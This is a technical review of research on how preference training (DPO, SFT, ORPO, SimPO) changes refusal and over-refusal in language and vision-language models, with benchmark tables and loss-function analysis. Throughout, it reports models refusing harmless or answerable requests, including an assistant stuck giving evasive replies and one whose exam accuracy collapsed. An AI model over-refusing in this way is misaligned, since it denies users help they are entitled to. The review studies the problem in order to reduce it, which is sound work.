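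Some of the "unanswerable" labels are debatable. About a third of the questions are in the subjective or philosophical group. One asks whether a lone giraffe in a wide landscape prompts reflection on humanity's search for belonging. Before training, one model answered with a short essay on solitude and the transience of life. The benchmark counts this answer as a failure, though many users would probably prefer it to a refusal.

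To raise the refusal rate, Zhu, Duan and colleagues built 5,000 pairs from four large models' responses to questions like these. Refusals, polished by GPT-4o and o1, became the chosen responses, and attempted answers became the rejected ones. To prevent both over-refusal and insufficient refusal, they then added 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset in which people corrected errors in models' descriptions of images. The added pairs meant that some chosen responses were not refusals, but these pairs mostly contrast a better answer with a worse one, so they contain few if any rejected refusals.

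The balancing should work differently in SFT and DPO. In SFT, half of the responses the model learns to reproduce are answers, while the pairs added in DPO only compare answers with each other.

On the main test of 1,320 unanswerable questions, SFT raised the refusal rate from 13.10% to 95.68% for InternVL2.5-8B and from 14.32% to 98.71% for InternVL2.5-2B. DPO raised it to 96.89% for the 8B model and 89.47% for the 2B model. SimPO, a preference method without a reference model, reached 99.62% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and ORPO's rates ranged from 96.74% to 97.50% across the three models.

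The next table gives a second test, with 1,058 questions from an image collection that the models hadn't trained on.

| Model and training | Questions refused (%) | Quality of reasons (1–10) | Helpfulness (1–10) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, before | 29.69 | 6.48 | 7.81 | 50.85 |
| Qwen 7B, DPO | 99.91 | 6.45 | 5.12 | 17.03 |
| Qwen 7B, SimPO | 98.49 | 5.02 | 6.58 | 51.19 |
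| Qwen 7B, ORPO | 92.53 | 3.94 | 6.98 | 49.83 |
| InternVL 8B, before | 8.78 | 5.03 | 5.52 | 53.11 |
| InternVL 8B, DPO | 95.53 | 4.54 | 5.78 | 52.89 |
| InternVL 8B, ORPO | 94.62 | 3.63 | 6.85 | 53.33 |
| InternVL 2B, before | 9.17 | 6.07 | 4.15 | 42.33 |
| InternVL 2B, DPO | 79.77 | 6.20 | 4.51 | 40.56 |
| InternVL 2B, SimPO | 77.79 | 5.61 | 4.77 | 42.56 |
| InternVL 2B, ORPO | 98.58 | 4.55 | 6.78 | 41.44 |

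The Qwen model trained with DPO refused 99.91% of the 1,058 questions, attempting only one. The benchmark's "honesty" score is this refusal rate, so a model that refused every question without looking at the image would score 100%.

The other columns don't measure over-refusal directly. A judge model scored the reasons only for responses that refused, so the figures before and after training cover very different sets of responses. Helpfulness covers all responses, but only to unanswerable questions. MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, is the only column based on questions that have correct answers.

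The 17.03 is therefore an accuracy score. The model lost two thirds of its correct answers on MMMU, and Zhu, Duan and colleagues don't explain why. Most MMMU questions are multiple choice, usually with about four options, so random guessing would score above 20%. The model scored lower than that, so it probably often didn't choose an option. It may have refused the exam questions, which would be over-refusal on a large scale, or written replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer. Reading a sample of the replies would show which.

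The collapse is also an exception among the 19 models trained across both experiments. The same Qwen model kept an accuracy of 50.62% after DPO in the main experiment, and the other 18 models stayed within about three points of their original accuracy. Training without rejected refusals therefore doesn't usually make a model refuse exam questions, but MMMU may not detect milder over-refusal because a list of options encourages a model to pick one.

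### The October 2026 follow-up

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether this training makes models refuse everything. They trained InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same four methods on 10,000 examples, at least 4,958 of which were questions of MoHoBench's four types. If they built the pairs as MoHoBench did, a refusal was again almost never the rejected response.

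The test used 900 held-out MoHoBench questions. A judge model classified each reply as mainly an answer or mainly a refusal, and separately marked replies that combined refusal language with a real attempt to answer. The table gives the percentage of refusals, with the percentage of mixed replies in brackets.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 (1.8) | 87.7 (27.9) | 40.4 (2.1) | 83.9 (33.2) | 20.0 (2.8) |
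| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 (1.6) | 90.3 (17.1) | 31.1 (1.0) | 87.3 (13.4) | 27.7 (1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 (2.4) | 94.9 (17.7) | 88.7 (24.1) | 94.2 (22.3) | 38.9 (2.6) |

SFT raised refusal the most in all three models, even though it uses no rejected responses. Chosen refusals alone are therefore enough to produce the increase.

The effect of DPO varied far more. It raised refusal by 54 points in Qwen and by less than 5 in InternVL3-8B. SimPO moved Qwen only to 38.9%, but the same base model had reached 99.62% in the MoHoBench experiment. The types of response in the data can't explain differences this large between models trained on the same examples. Training settings such as the learning rate probably matter a lot, and each model's initial tendency to refuse may too.

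The mixed replies suggest that some of the models learned the wording of refusals better than they learned to withhold an answer. The judge gave each reply one main label, so a reply could count as a refusal and still contain an answer. After DPO, 88.7% of Qwen's replies were refusals and 24.1% were mixed. Even if every mixed reply was among the refusals, about 65% of all replies were refusals with no answer, well above the 34.7% before training.

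The models' stated reasons for refusing are weak evidence that they had noticed something missing from the image. Qwen cited insufficient visual evidence in 220 of its 312 refusals before training and in all 854 after SFT. But if the chosen refusals gave such reasons, as MoHoBench's did, a model could have learned to repeat them regardless of the image.

#### Indiscriminate refusal or a narrower change

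Suresh and colleagues checked for indiscriminate refusal in two ways. They asked each of the 12 trained models to explain what was in each of 176 images, and no model ever refused. They also tested the models on 650 MMMU questions. Accuracy changed by between −2.15 and +0.92 points, and every confidence interval for the change included zero. The Qwen model trained with DPO lost 1.23 points and showed no sign of the earlier collapse to 17.03%.

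These results show that the models don't refuse everything, but not that they refuse only what they should, because a request to describe an image is very easy to recognise as answerable. DPO raised Qwen's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 34.7% to 88.7%, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 15. If the same multiplication applied to every prompt, as in the simplified model with a single number $b$, a 5% refusal rate on an answerable question would rise to 44%. A refusal rate of 1 in 10,000 on a description request would stay below 0.2%, and 176 such requests would most likely produce no refusals.

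Another experiment in the same study supports this concern. For each model, Suresh and colleagues subtracted its average hidden state on questions it answered from its average on questions it refused. They then added the difference to the hidden state during generation on every prompt. Without any extra instruction, this raised refusal on the unanswerable questions by 4.4 to 8.0 points, but each model still answered all 704 description requests. So this check can miss a push toward refusal that is applied to every prompt. The push was much weaker than SFT, though, and the check might have detected a stronger one.

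The post-training change is therefore narrower than blanket refusal, but the experiments don't establish how narrow. Testing this would require answerable questions in the style of the unanswerable ones, preferably about the same images. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they have none. For example, if "What is the purpose of the item on the table?" is unanswerable because the table holds several items, the same question about a table with a single telephone would be a good match. Over-refusal would be most likely on such matched questions, since models trained to refuse harmful prompts are also most likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble them.

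### Evasive assistants trained on harmlessness comparisons

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier assistant that Anthropic had trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute these problems to the comparisons, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

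On harmful requests, these comparisons had much the same structure as MoHoBench's refusal pairs, since an evasive reply could be preferred for being harmless whether or not it engaged with the request. The full dataset was less one-sided because it also included helpfulness comparisons, in which an evasive reply to an ordinary request would usually be rejected. Those rejections evidently didn't stop evasiveness from spreading to controversial questions, possibly because few of the helpfulness prompts resembled such questions. If so, rejected refusals would help most on harmless prompts that look harmful.

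Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that their new method made the assistant far less evasive. An AI system replaced the crowdworkers and compared responses for harmlessness according to written principles. But the model had first been trained on its own revised responses to harmful requests, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparisons alone. The researchers knew the data well, but they didn't test their explanation of the earlier assistant's evasiveness in a controlled experiment.

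### Who wrote the chosen refusals

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Index SLM Technical Report* that when the training data had no rejected refusals, whether the model over-refused depended on who wrote the chosen ones. Their 1.9-billion-parameter chat model, from the Chinese video company Bilibili, was trained with SFT and then with DPO on more than 100,000 preference pairs, some of which were meant to teach it which requests to refuse.

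Li and colleagues tried two sources for the chosen refusals. One was human-written refusals, each paired with the SFT model's own response as the rejected one. The other was the SFT model itself, which they told to refuse through the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. They report that the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget earlier training. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without increasing its refusals of harmless ones, so they chose that source.

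Their explanation is perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability per token. The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model. This is consistent with how DPO works, because once the chosen and rejected responses have diverged, it changes an unlikely token's logit more than a likely one's. Unlikely text therefore tends to produce larger updates, which can have larger side effects on other prompts.

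The report's one example suggests another explanation. The human-written response to a question about how to create a computer virus begins "I am sorry, but I cannot answer this question for now" and invites the user to ask something else. It would fit any prompt, whereas the model's own refusal mentions computer viruses. Training on the generic text could make a generic refusal more likely on any prompt, even if the text had low perplexity. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing generic refusals written by the model with specific ones written by people.

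The evidence is limited. Li and colleagues report the result without giving refusal rates or describing the test. The model is also small, and a larger one might handle unfamiliar text better. The full dataset also included writing and instruction-following pairs. Some of the rejected responses in those pairs may have been refusals, which could have reduced over-refusal under both schemes.

Even so, the result is hard to explain by rejected responses alone. Both schemes used refusals as the chosen responses to unsafe requests, but only one inflated refusal. A lack of rejected refusals allows over-refusal, but the wording and source of the chosen refusals may determine whether it occurs.

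The same factor may have contributed to the MoHoBench results. Much larger models wrote the chosen refusals, and GPT-4o and o1 edited them further, so the 2- to 8-billion-parameter models trained on them likely assigned them low probability before training. Repeating the experiment with the same rejected answers, but with refusals written by the trained models themselves, would show how much of the rise to 99.91% came from the source of the text.

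## Safety refusals as the rejected answer to harmless requests

The standard way to reduce safety over-refusal is to add harmless requests that look harmful to the preference data, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. For "How can I kill a Python process?", the chosen response explains how to stop the program and the rejected one apologizes and declines to help. Developers can train on these pairs alone or mix them with pairs on harmful requests, in which the refusal is chosen and a harmful answer is rejected.

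General preference data may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. *DPO-AHR* (Ju and Shimada, 2026), a conference paper published without peer review, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 examples from HH-RLHF. Refusals of 100 harmless prompts that are easily confused with harmful ones rose from 3% to 31%, while unsafe answers to 100 harmful prompts fell from 4% to 1%. Some of the new refusals may be defensible, because a judge model rated 12% of the original model's replies to the "harmless" prompts as unsafe, and only 4% after training. As with Anthropic's earlier evasive assistant, probably few of the helpfulness comparisons concerned requests that look harmful.

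### Why harmful and harmless requests interfere

*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, an ICLR 2026 paper, traces over-refusal to the similarity between how models internally represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes more often. During training, one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached about a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form.

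The researchers then estimated $\mathcal{K}$, the overlap in parameters between prompts. It was high between harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes, and SFT hardly changed it. The model therefore learned to refuse without learning to separate the two groups. Chen and colleagues think existing remedies still explain little about why correctly labelled training data lead to over-refusal. A high $\mathcal{K}$ explains how refusals spread, but not why pretraining made the prompts so similar.

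Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation based on wording. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless parts, such as a request to create a video or the phrase "Can you help me", and the model can learn to associate these with refusal too. If so, the most useful harmless prompts for preference pairs would contain the same phrases. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) links over-refusal to prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful, and selects prompts from that region to reduce over-refusal. Under either explanation, easy harmless prompts should help less.

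### How reduced refusal could spread to harmful requests

The main objection to training against refusals of harmless requests is that, when those requests resemble harmful ones, the training could also reduce correct refusals of harmful requests. DPO adds to this concern because it strongly lowers the probability of the rejected response, and a model may use the same stock refusal for both kinds of request.

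The usual reply is that pairs on harmful requests, with refusals chosen, can contain the spread. A simple model shows when this should work. Suppose each pair on a harmless request lowers the log odds of refusing harmless requests by 1 and the log odds of refusing harmful ones by $k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. Each pair on a harmful request has the opposite effect, raising the log odds of refusing harmful requests by 1 and harmless ones by $k$. If a share $m$ of the pairs concern harmful requests, the average changes per pair are

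$$\Delta_{\text{harmless}}=mk-(1-m),\qquad \Delta_{\text{harmful}}=m-(1-m)k$$

Over-refusal falls without any loss of correct refusals when

$$\frac{k}{1+k}\le m<\frac{1}{1+k}$$

This condition holds when the share of harmful requests is between 17% and 83% if $k$ is 0.2, or between 44% and 56% if $k$ is 0.8. If the data contains no harmful requests, training makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests whenever $k$ is above zero.

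Real pairs don't all have equal effects. If refusals of harmful requests start to become less likely relative to the rejected answers, DPO gives more weight to the pairs that favour refusal, which should make the acceptable range wider than in the simple model. But this correction can be weak. With $\beta$ at 0.025, a pair whose margin $u$ has dropped to −10 has a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.50 at the start.

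### POROver

In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) tested a mixture of the two kinds of pair, using DPO with that value of $\beta$. They started from models that were already safe but over-refused. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they had fine-tuned on GPT-4o's responses to 20,000 general instructions and 20,000 harmful ones.

For the harmless part of the preference data, Karaman and colleagues collected prompts from OR-Bench's set of 80,000, excluding those they later used for testing. They kept the prompts that the model refused and used its refusals as the rejected responses. GPT-4o then wrote eight responses to each prompt. Karaman and colleagues discarded any refusals among these and used a reward model to pick the most helpful response as the chosen one.

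Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, scored GPT-4o's eight existing responses to each harmful instruction. The safest became the chosen response, even if it wasn't an explicit refusal, and the least safe became the rejected one.

The table gives the results for two models. The over-refusal columns show the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the unsafe columns show the percentage of harmful prompts that led to disallowed content.

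| Model | OR-Bench: over-refusal | OR-Bench: unsafe | XSTest: over-refusal | XSTest: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 42.4 | 1.4 | 10.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 17.9 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Phi-3-7B, before | 45.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3-7B, after | 15.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

On OR-Bench, the Llama model wrongly refused about 323 fewer of the 1,319 harmless prompts and gave about five more unsafe responses to the 655 harmful ones. That increase could easily be chance. Both models showed the same small rise, so a slight spread of compliance to harmful prompts is plausible, but the trade-off was still very favourable. Karaman and colleagues also found that the models still resisted adversarial prompts.

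The improvement was much smaller on XSTest, where the Llama model went from 27 wrongful refusals to 23. Karaman and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the model already answered most XSTest prompts. However, the training also removed a smaller share of the wrongful refusals on XSTest, 15% compared with 58% on OR-Bench. The harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the OR-Bench test, so part of the gain may be specific to that style of prompt.

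The safety results have a similar weakness, because Llama Guard 2 both selected the harmful pairs and classified the trained models' responses. A model could also refuse fewer harmful requests and still have a low unsafe rate, if Llama Guard 2 classified its replies as safe.

#### Over-refusal before the preference pairs

Most of the over-refusal that POROver removed came from the earlier safety training. Before the 20,000 harmful instructions were added to its SFT data, the Llama model refused 8.0% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, and 8.4% of its responses to the harmful ones were unsafe. Safety training cut unsafe responses to 1.4% but raised over-refusal to 42.4%. DPO then reversed about 71% of that rise while keeping most of the gain in safety.

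The source of the safety responses had an even larger effect. When Karaman and colleagues used 2,000 responses from GPT-3.5 instead, the model reached a similar level of safety but refused 88.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-3.5's responses to harmful instructions averaged 60 words, compared with 197 for GPT-4o's. A short refusal tends to contain little detail about the request, so a model could more easily learn to use it for any alarming prompt. However, the datasets also differed in size, and it took ten times as many GPT-4o responses to reach that level of safety.

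#### Changing the mix of pairs

Karaman and colleagues also varied which harmful prompts entered the preference data. They used a threshold $\tau$ and kept a harmful prompt only if one of its responses had a safety score below $\tau$ and another had a score above $1-\tau$. They tried five values:

| $\tau$ | Harmful prompts in the data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | safety fell significantly, minimal gains in usefulness |
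| 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | those with strongly contrasting responses | similar balance of safety and usefulness |
| 0.5 | also those with weakly contrasting responses | high safety, low usefulness |

The first row is direct evidence that reduced refusal can spread, and the middle row is direct evidence that harmful prompts can limit the spread. The low usefulness in the last row means that over-refusal stayed high, as the simple model predicts when too many pairs favour refusing. The middle values gave similar results, which suggests that the acceptable range is fairly wide, at least for these models.

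The grid doesn't give a recommended ratio, because raising $\tau$ both adds harmful prompts and admits pairs whose two responses are closer in safety. This smaller difference in safety could matter by itself. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on harmful prompts where both responses were refusals made models refuse less.

Karaman and colleagues suspect that, without harmful prompts, the model learns to comply with everything. That would explain the loss of safety, but a model that complies with everything should almost never over-refuse, and they report only minimal gains in usefulness. If those gains were minimal relative to the starting model, unconditional compliance can't be the whole explanation, but they may have been minimal only relative to the other settings.

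### Helpful answers without rejected refusals

Each harmless example in POROver pairs a rejected refusal with a helpful answer from GPT-4o, so comparing the model before and after DPO can't show which of the two reduced over-refusal. Experiments with SFT show the effect of training on helpful answers alone.

*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman et al., 2024) introduced CoCoNot, a dataset covering requests that a model should decline, such as unsafe requests, incomplete questions and requests for abilities the model lacks. Its contrast set has about 1,000 preference examples built on similar requests that the model should answer, with a helpful answer preferred over a refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava et al., 2024) used these as SFT examples, so its models learned from the helpful answers but not from the rejected refusals.

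The table gives the percentage of requests refused by Llama-3 8B models trained on UltraChat, a general conversation dataset, with and without CoCoNot's roughly 10,000 refusals and its contrast set.

| SFT data | Contrast requests | Unsafe requests | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.3 | 55.2 | 37.7 |
| With refusals | 31.8 | 99.2 | 92.4 |
| With refusals and contrast set | 18.2 | 99.2 | 86.6 |

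Adding the helpful answers cut over-refusal from 31.8% to 18.2%, even though the data had ten refusals for every contrast example. Refusal of unsafe requests didn't change, but refusal of incomplete requests fell by almost six points. Refusal can therefore fall beyond harmless requests even when no refusals are used as rejected answers, and a test limited to unsafe requests could miss this. However, refusal rose by two to three points in two of CoCoNot's other categories.

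A more even ratio worked better in another experiment by Jain and colleagues. They trained models to decline questions about events after the models' training data ended and questions that were unclear about time. With 2,000 such refusals in the data, the models also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding one answerable, dated question for each refusal prevented the rise. Those models also began each response with a special token marking it as an answer or a refusal, which may have helped.

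#### Contrastive refinement

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* compared two ways of using XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding them to the SFT data with helpful answers reduced over-refusal less than contrastive refinement, a separate stage before SFT that uses the same prompts without responses.

The contrastive stage compares the model's hidden states at a middle layer for the 250 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. Its loss pulls together the states of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those from different groups, with a stronger push for prompts that the model hardly distinguishes. The later layers stay frozen. Under some assumptions, the similarity of the hidden states provably sets an upper limit on $\mathcal{K}$. Lowering this limit doesn't guarantee that $\mathcal{K}$ falls, but the $\mathcal{K}$ measured between harmful prompts and their look-alikes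 was substantially lower after training. In the simple model above, this corresponds to a smaller $k$.

The models then went through the same safety SFT as before. The next table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused on two tests, and the percentage of its responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe.

| Model and training | OR-Bench refused | XSTest refused | Safe responses |
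|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety SFT | 28 | 27 | 72 |
| with helpful answers | 31 | 25 | 77 |
| with contrastive stage | 17 | 2 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety SFT | 66 | 34 | 95 |
| with helpful answers | 47 | 26 | 95 |
| with contrastive stage | 29 | 7 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B, safety SFT | 41 | 21 | 93 |
| with helpful answers | 41 | 16 | 91 |
| with contrastive stage | 15 | 7 | 91 |

Both additions used the XSTest prompts in training, so the OR-Bench column is the fairer test. Adding helpful answers reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench in only one of the three models. Even on XSTest, Qwen2.5-7B refused 26% of prompts whose helpful answers had been in its training data. But 250 examples are only about 1% of that dataset, and a larger set might have worked as well as CoCoNot's did.

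The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal much more. Safety changed little for the two larger models and improved for the smallest, but some of Llama's scores on multiple-choice tests fell by several points. This method uses no rejected refusals, so they aren't necessary for reducing over-refusal. The comparison doesn't show how well training with them would have worked on the same 250 prompts.

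### Separating the rejected refusal from the helpful answer

To isolate the effect of rejecting refusals, an experimenter could train three copies of a model on the same helpful answers. The first would use SFT, the second DPO with refusals as the rejected responses, and the third DPO with poor answers as the rejected responses. The third copy would show whether any difference between the first two came from rejecting refusals or just from using DPO. All three would need the same data on harmful requests. None of the experiments above makes this full comparison.

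Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) use a similar design in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*. They train models to decline questions about a harmless topic, such as rivers, while still answering questions about related ones, such as oceans. Using harmless topics reduces the influence of a model's earlier safety training. One version of each model gets SFT on 1,920 examples of refusals and ordinary answers. Another gets SFT and then DPO on 960 pairs, where the preferred response is a refusal for the forbidden topic and an answer for other topics.

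The second version therefore adds rejected refusals on permitted topics. But it also adds rejected answers on the forbidden topic and five more passes of training, so comparing the two versions wouldn't isolate the effect of the rejected refusals either. In Vasisht and colleagues' overall results, fine-tuning balanced refusing the forbidden topic and answering related ones better than prompting or altering hidden states did. With fine-tuning, the rate of refusing subtopics of the forbidden topic, such as the Nile, was within about 10 points of the rate of answering related topics. With the other methods, the gap was 26 to 47 points, which they interpret as over-refusal. Models also over-refused more when the forbidden topic was narrower, as expected if the most closely related topics are the hardest to distinguish from the forbidden one.

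Over-refusal can also fall after DPO even when no pair rejects a refusal of a harmless request. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safe responses to harmful prompts in Hausa, then applied DPO with those same responses as the chosen ones. With 3,000 human-corrected examples, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after SFT and 11.0% after DPO. It refused every harmful prompt at both stages. The rejected responses were meant to be harmful answers to harmful prompts, so these pairs directly pushed the model toward refusing.

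Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse, because it widens the gap between refusals and harmful compliance. But that gap doesn't explain why the model would refuse fewer harmless prompts. DPO seems more likely to have undone much of what the model learned from SFT. The untuned model refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts, close to the rate after DPO. Its Hausa was also very poor, and its refusals of harmful prompts scored 0.021 for quality. SFT raised that score to 0.238, and DPO lowered it to 0.023.

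The study's figures also conflict with its definitions. A judge model labelled each reply to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and the helpfulness score counts a partly helpful reply as half. If the model refused 11.0% of prompts, the other 89.0% of replies should be at least partly helpful and the score should be at least 0.445, but the reported score is 0.255. Many replies must have fallen outside the three labels, or the judge must have scored refusal and helpfulness inconsistently. Garbled replies that neither help nor refuse would explain the mismatch, and they would lower the measured over-refusal rate without answering the user.

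## Whether the rejected side matters or only the chosen side

In the experiments that trained models not to refuse answerable or harmless prompts, the chosen responses were good answers. SFT on CoCoNot's contrast set reduced over-refusal using only the good answers. The chosen responses may therefore account for most of the reduction, and the choice of rejected responses may matter little.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that, for DPO in general, a model's performance after training depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. Once the two responses in a pair differ enough, the quality of the rejected one should have only a limited effect.

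### The model that minimises the DPO loss

The argument begins with the model that would make the DPO loss as small as possible. Let $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ be how often $y$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ in the dataset, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ how often it is the rejected one. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from these two distributions, the best model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

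Training therefore favours responses that are chosen more often than they are rejected, starting from the reference model's probabilities. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responces come from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel. The best model then reproduces the chosen responses, so their quality limits how good it can be.

If two sets of rejected responses differ only in responses that are almost never chosen, the ratio for those responses can be close to zero with either set, so Pan and colleagues expect similar results from both. They think a wide quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because the chosen responses tend to be better when the gap is wide.

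They also analyse an online version of DPO, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. If every pair has the same weight, the pushes against likely and unlikely rejected responses cancel on average. For small $\beta$, training is then approximately SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

This cancellation doesn't happen in datasets built to reduce over-refusal. In POROver, the model wrote the rejected responses to harmless prompts, but Karaman and colleagues kept only the refusals. Averaging over refusals alone gives

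$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\ \text{refusal})}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)$$

where $P_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)$ is the total probability of refusing in any wording. At the start of training, the rejected term therefore pushes directly against refusing.

The formula for the best model also assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, which they rarely are, because a rater or reward model usually compares them to decide which one to mark as chosen. And with $\beta$ at 0.1 the exponent is 10, so modest differences in the ratio become very large differences in probability. Normal training stops long before it reaches such a model, so the formula is better for predicting the direction of change than the result.

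### Experiments on response quality

Pan and colleagues tested the argument on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model without preference training. They scored the responses to each prompt with a reward model and picked five, ranging from best to worst. They then varied one side of the pairs while holding the other fixed. The table gives average scores over three runs with 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the model's responses to a baseline's, adjusted for length.

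| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – (before DPO) | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| best | worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| best | low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| best | medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| best | high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| high | worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| low | worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, whereas varying the rejected responses changed it by at most 2.9. The rejected responses covered a wider range of average reward scores than the chosen ones, so their smaller effect wasn't due to a narrower range.

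The difference is smaller on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at 6.1 points for the chosen side and 3.6 for the rejected side. Pairing the best chosen responses with the worst rejected ones gave the highest score on four of the five benchmarks, though this pattern didn't hold on a second, smaller set of prompts. The rejected side therefore seems to have a small effect on these benchmarks.

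Another test kept the chosen responses the same but used worse rejected ones. This widened the average reward gap from 1.92 to 3.54, but the AlpacaEval score rose only from 31.6 to 33.0. As predicted, online DPO also performed much like SFT on the same chosen responses. It scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for SFT, and the two were within a point of each other on the other benchmarks.

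*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a similar limit. Across 21 preference datasets, performance rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on the paper's scale, then levelled off. Below that point, a worse rejected response can help by widening the gap. The size of the gap didn't fully explain performance, and the paper doesn't establish which other differences between the responses matter. It may matter, for example, whether one response refuses and the other answers.

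### An optimal distribution of rejected responses

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, start from the opposite assumption. They suppose that the chosen responses come from the reference model, which is roughly true if SFT trained it on those same responses. They then ask which rejected responses would make DPO produce a desired target model, $\pi^*$. The answer is

$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

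The rejected responses should follow the reference model's distribution, with extra weight on responses the target model should produce less often.

This agrees with the formula from Pan and colleagues, since setting $\pi_w$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ there and solving for $\pi_l$ gives the formula above. The two papers emphasise different sides because they hold different sides fixed. When the responses on one side are typical of the reference model, only those on the other side provide information about what to change.

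Suppose a model refuses 40% of a group of harmless prompts, and the target is 5%. If all refusals are treated as one response and all answers as another, then by the formula, reaching the target requires 89% of the rejected responses to be refusals when $\beta$ is 1, or 46% when $\beta$ is 0.1. These shares assume that 40% of the chosen responses are refusals too, as they would be if the reference model wrote them. Developers normally remove refusals from the chosen responses to harmless prompts, so the shares don't apply directly to real datasets. But the formula implies that a model will refuse less if refusals are rejected more often than they are chosen.

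Won and colleagues checked their theory on synthetic distributions, where standard DPO recovered the target. A language model is a much harder case because its responses share parameters and the dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### Selecting rejected responses by reward

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that the choice of rejected response can have a large effect on general quality. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores. They then selected responses at seven positions in that distribution and trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

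The table gives AlpacaEval scores, adjusted for length, when the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one.

| Position of the rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| 1 below | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
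| Mean | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| 1 above | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| 2 above | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |

Rejected responses two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score hardly changed between that position and the mean, which fits the claim of a limited effect, but it fell by 22 points when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues also expect training to weaken when there is too little contrast between the two responses, so the disagreement is mainly about very poor rejected responses. Using the worst response as the rejected one gave a score five points lower than using one at the best position.

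Xiao and colleagues attribute that drop to overfitting. Pairs that used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They estimate that the lowest of 200 scores is about 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, so these responses are outliers. To avoid such outliers with less compute, they suggest rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random responses.

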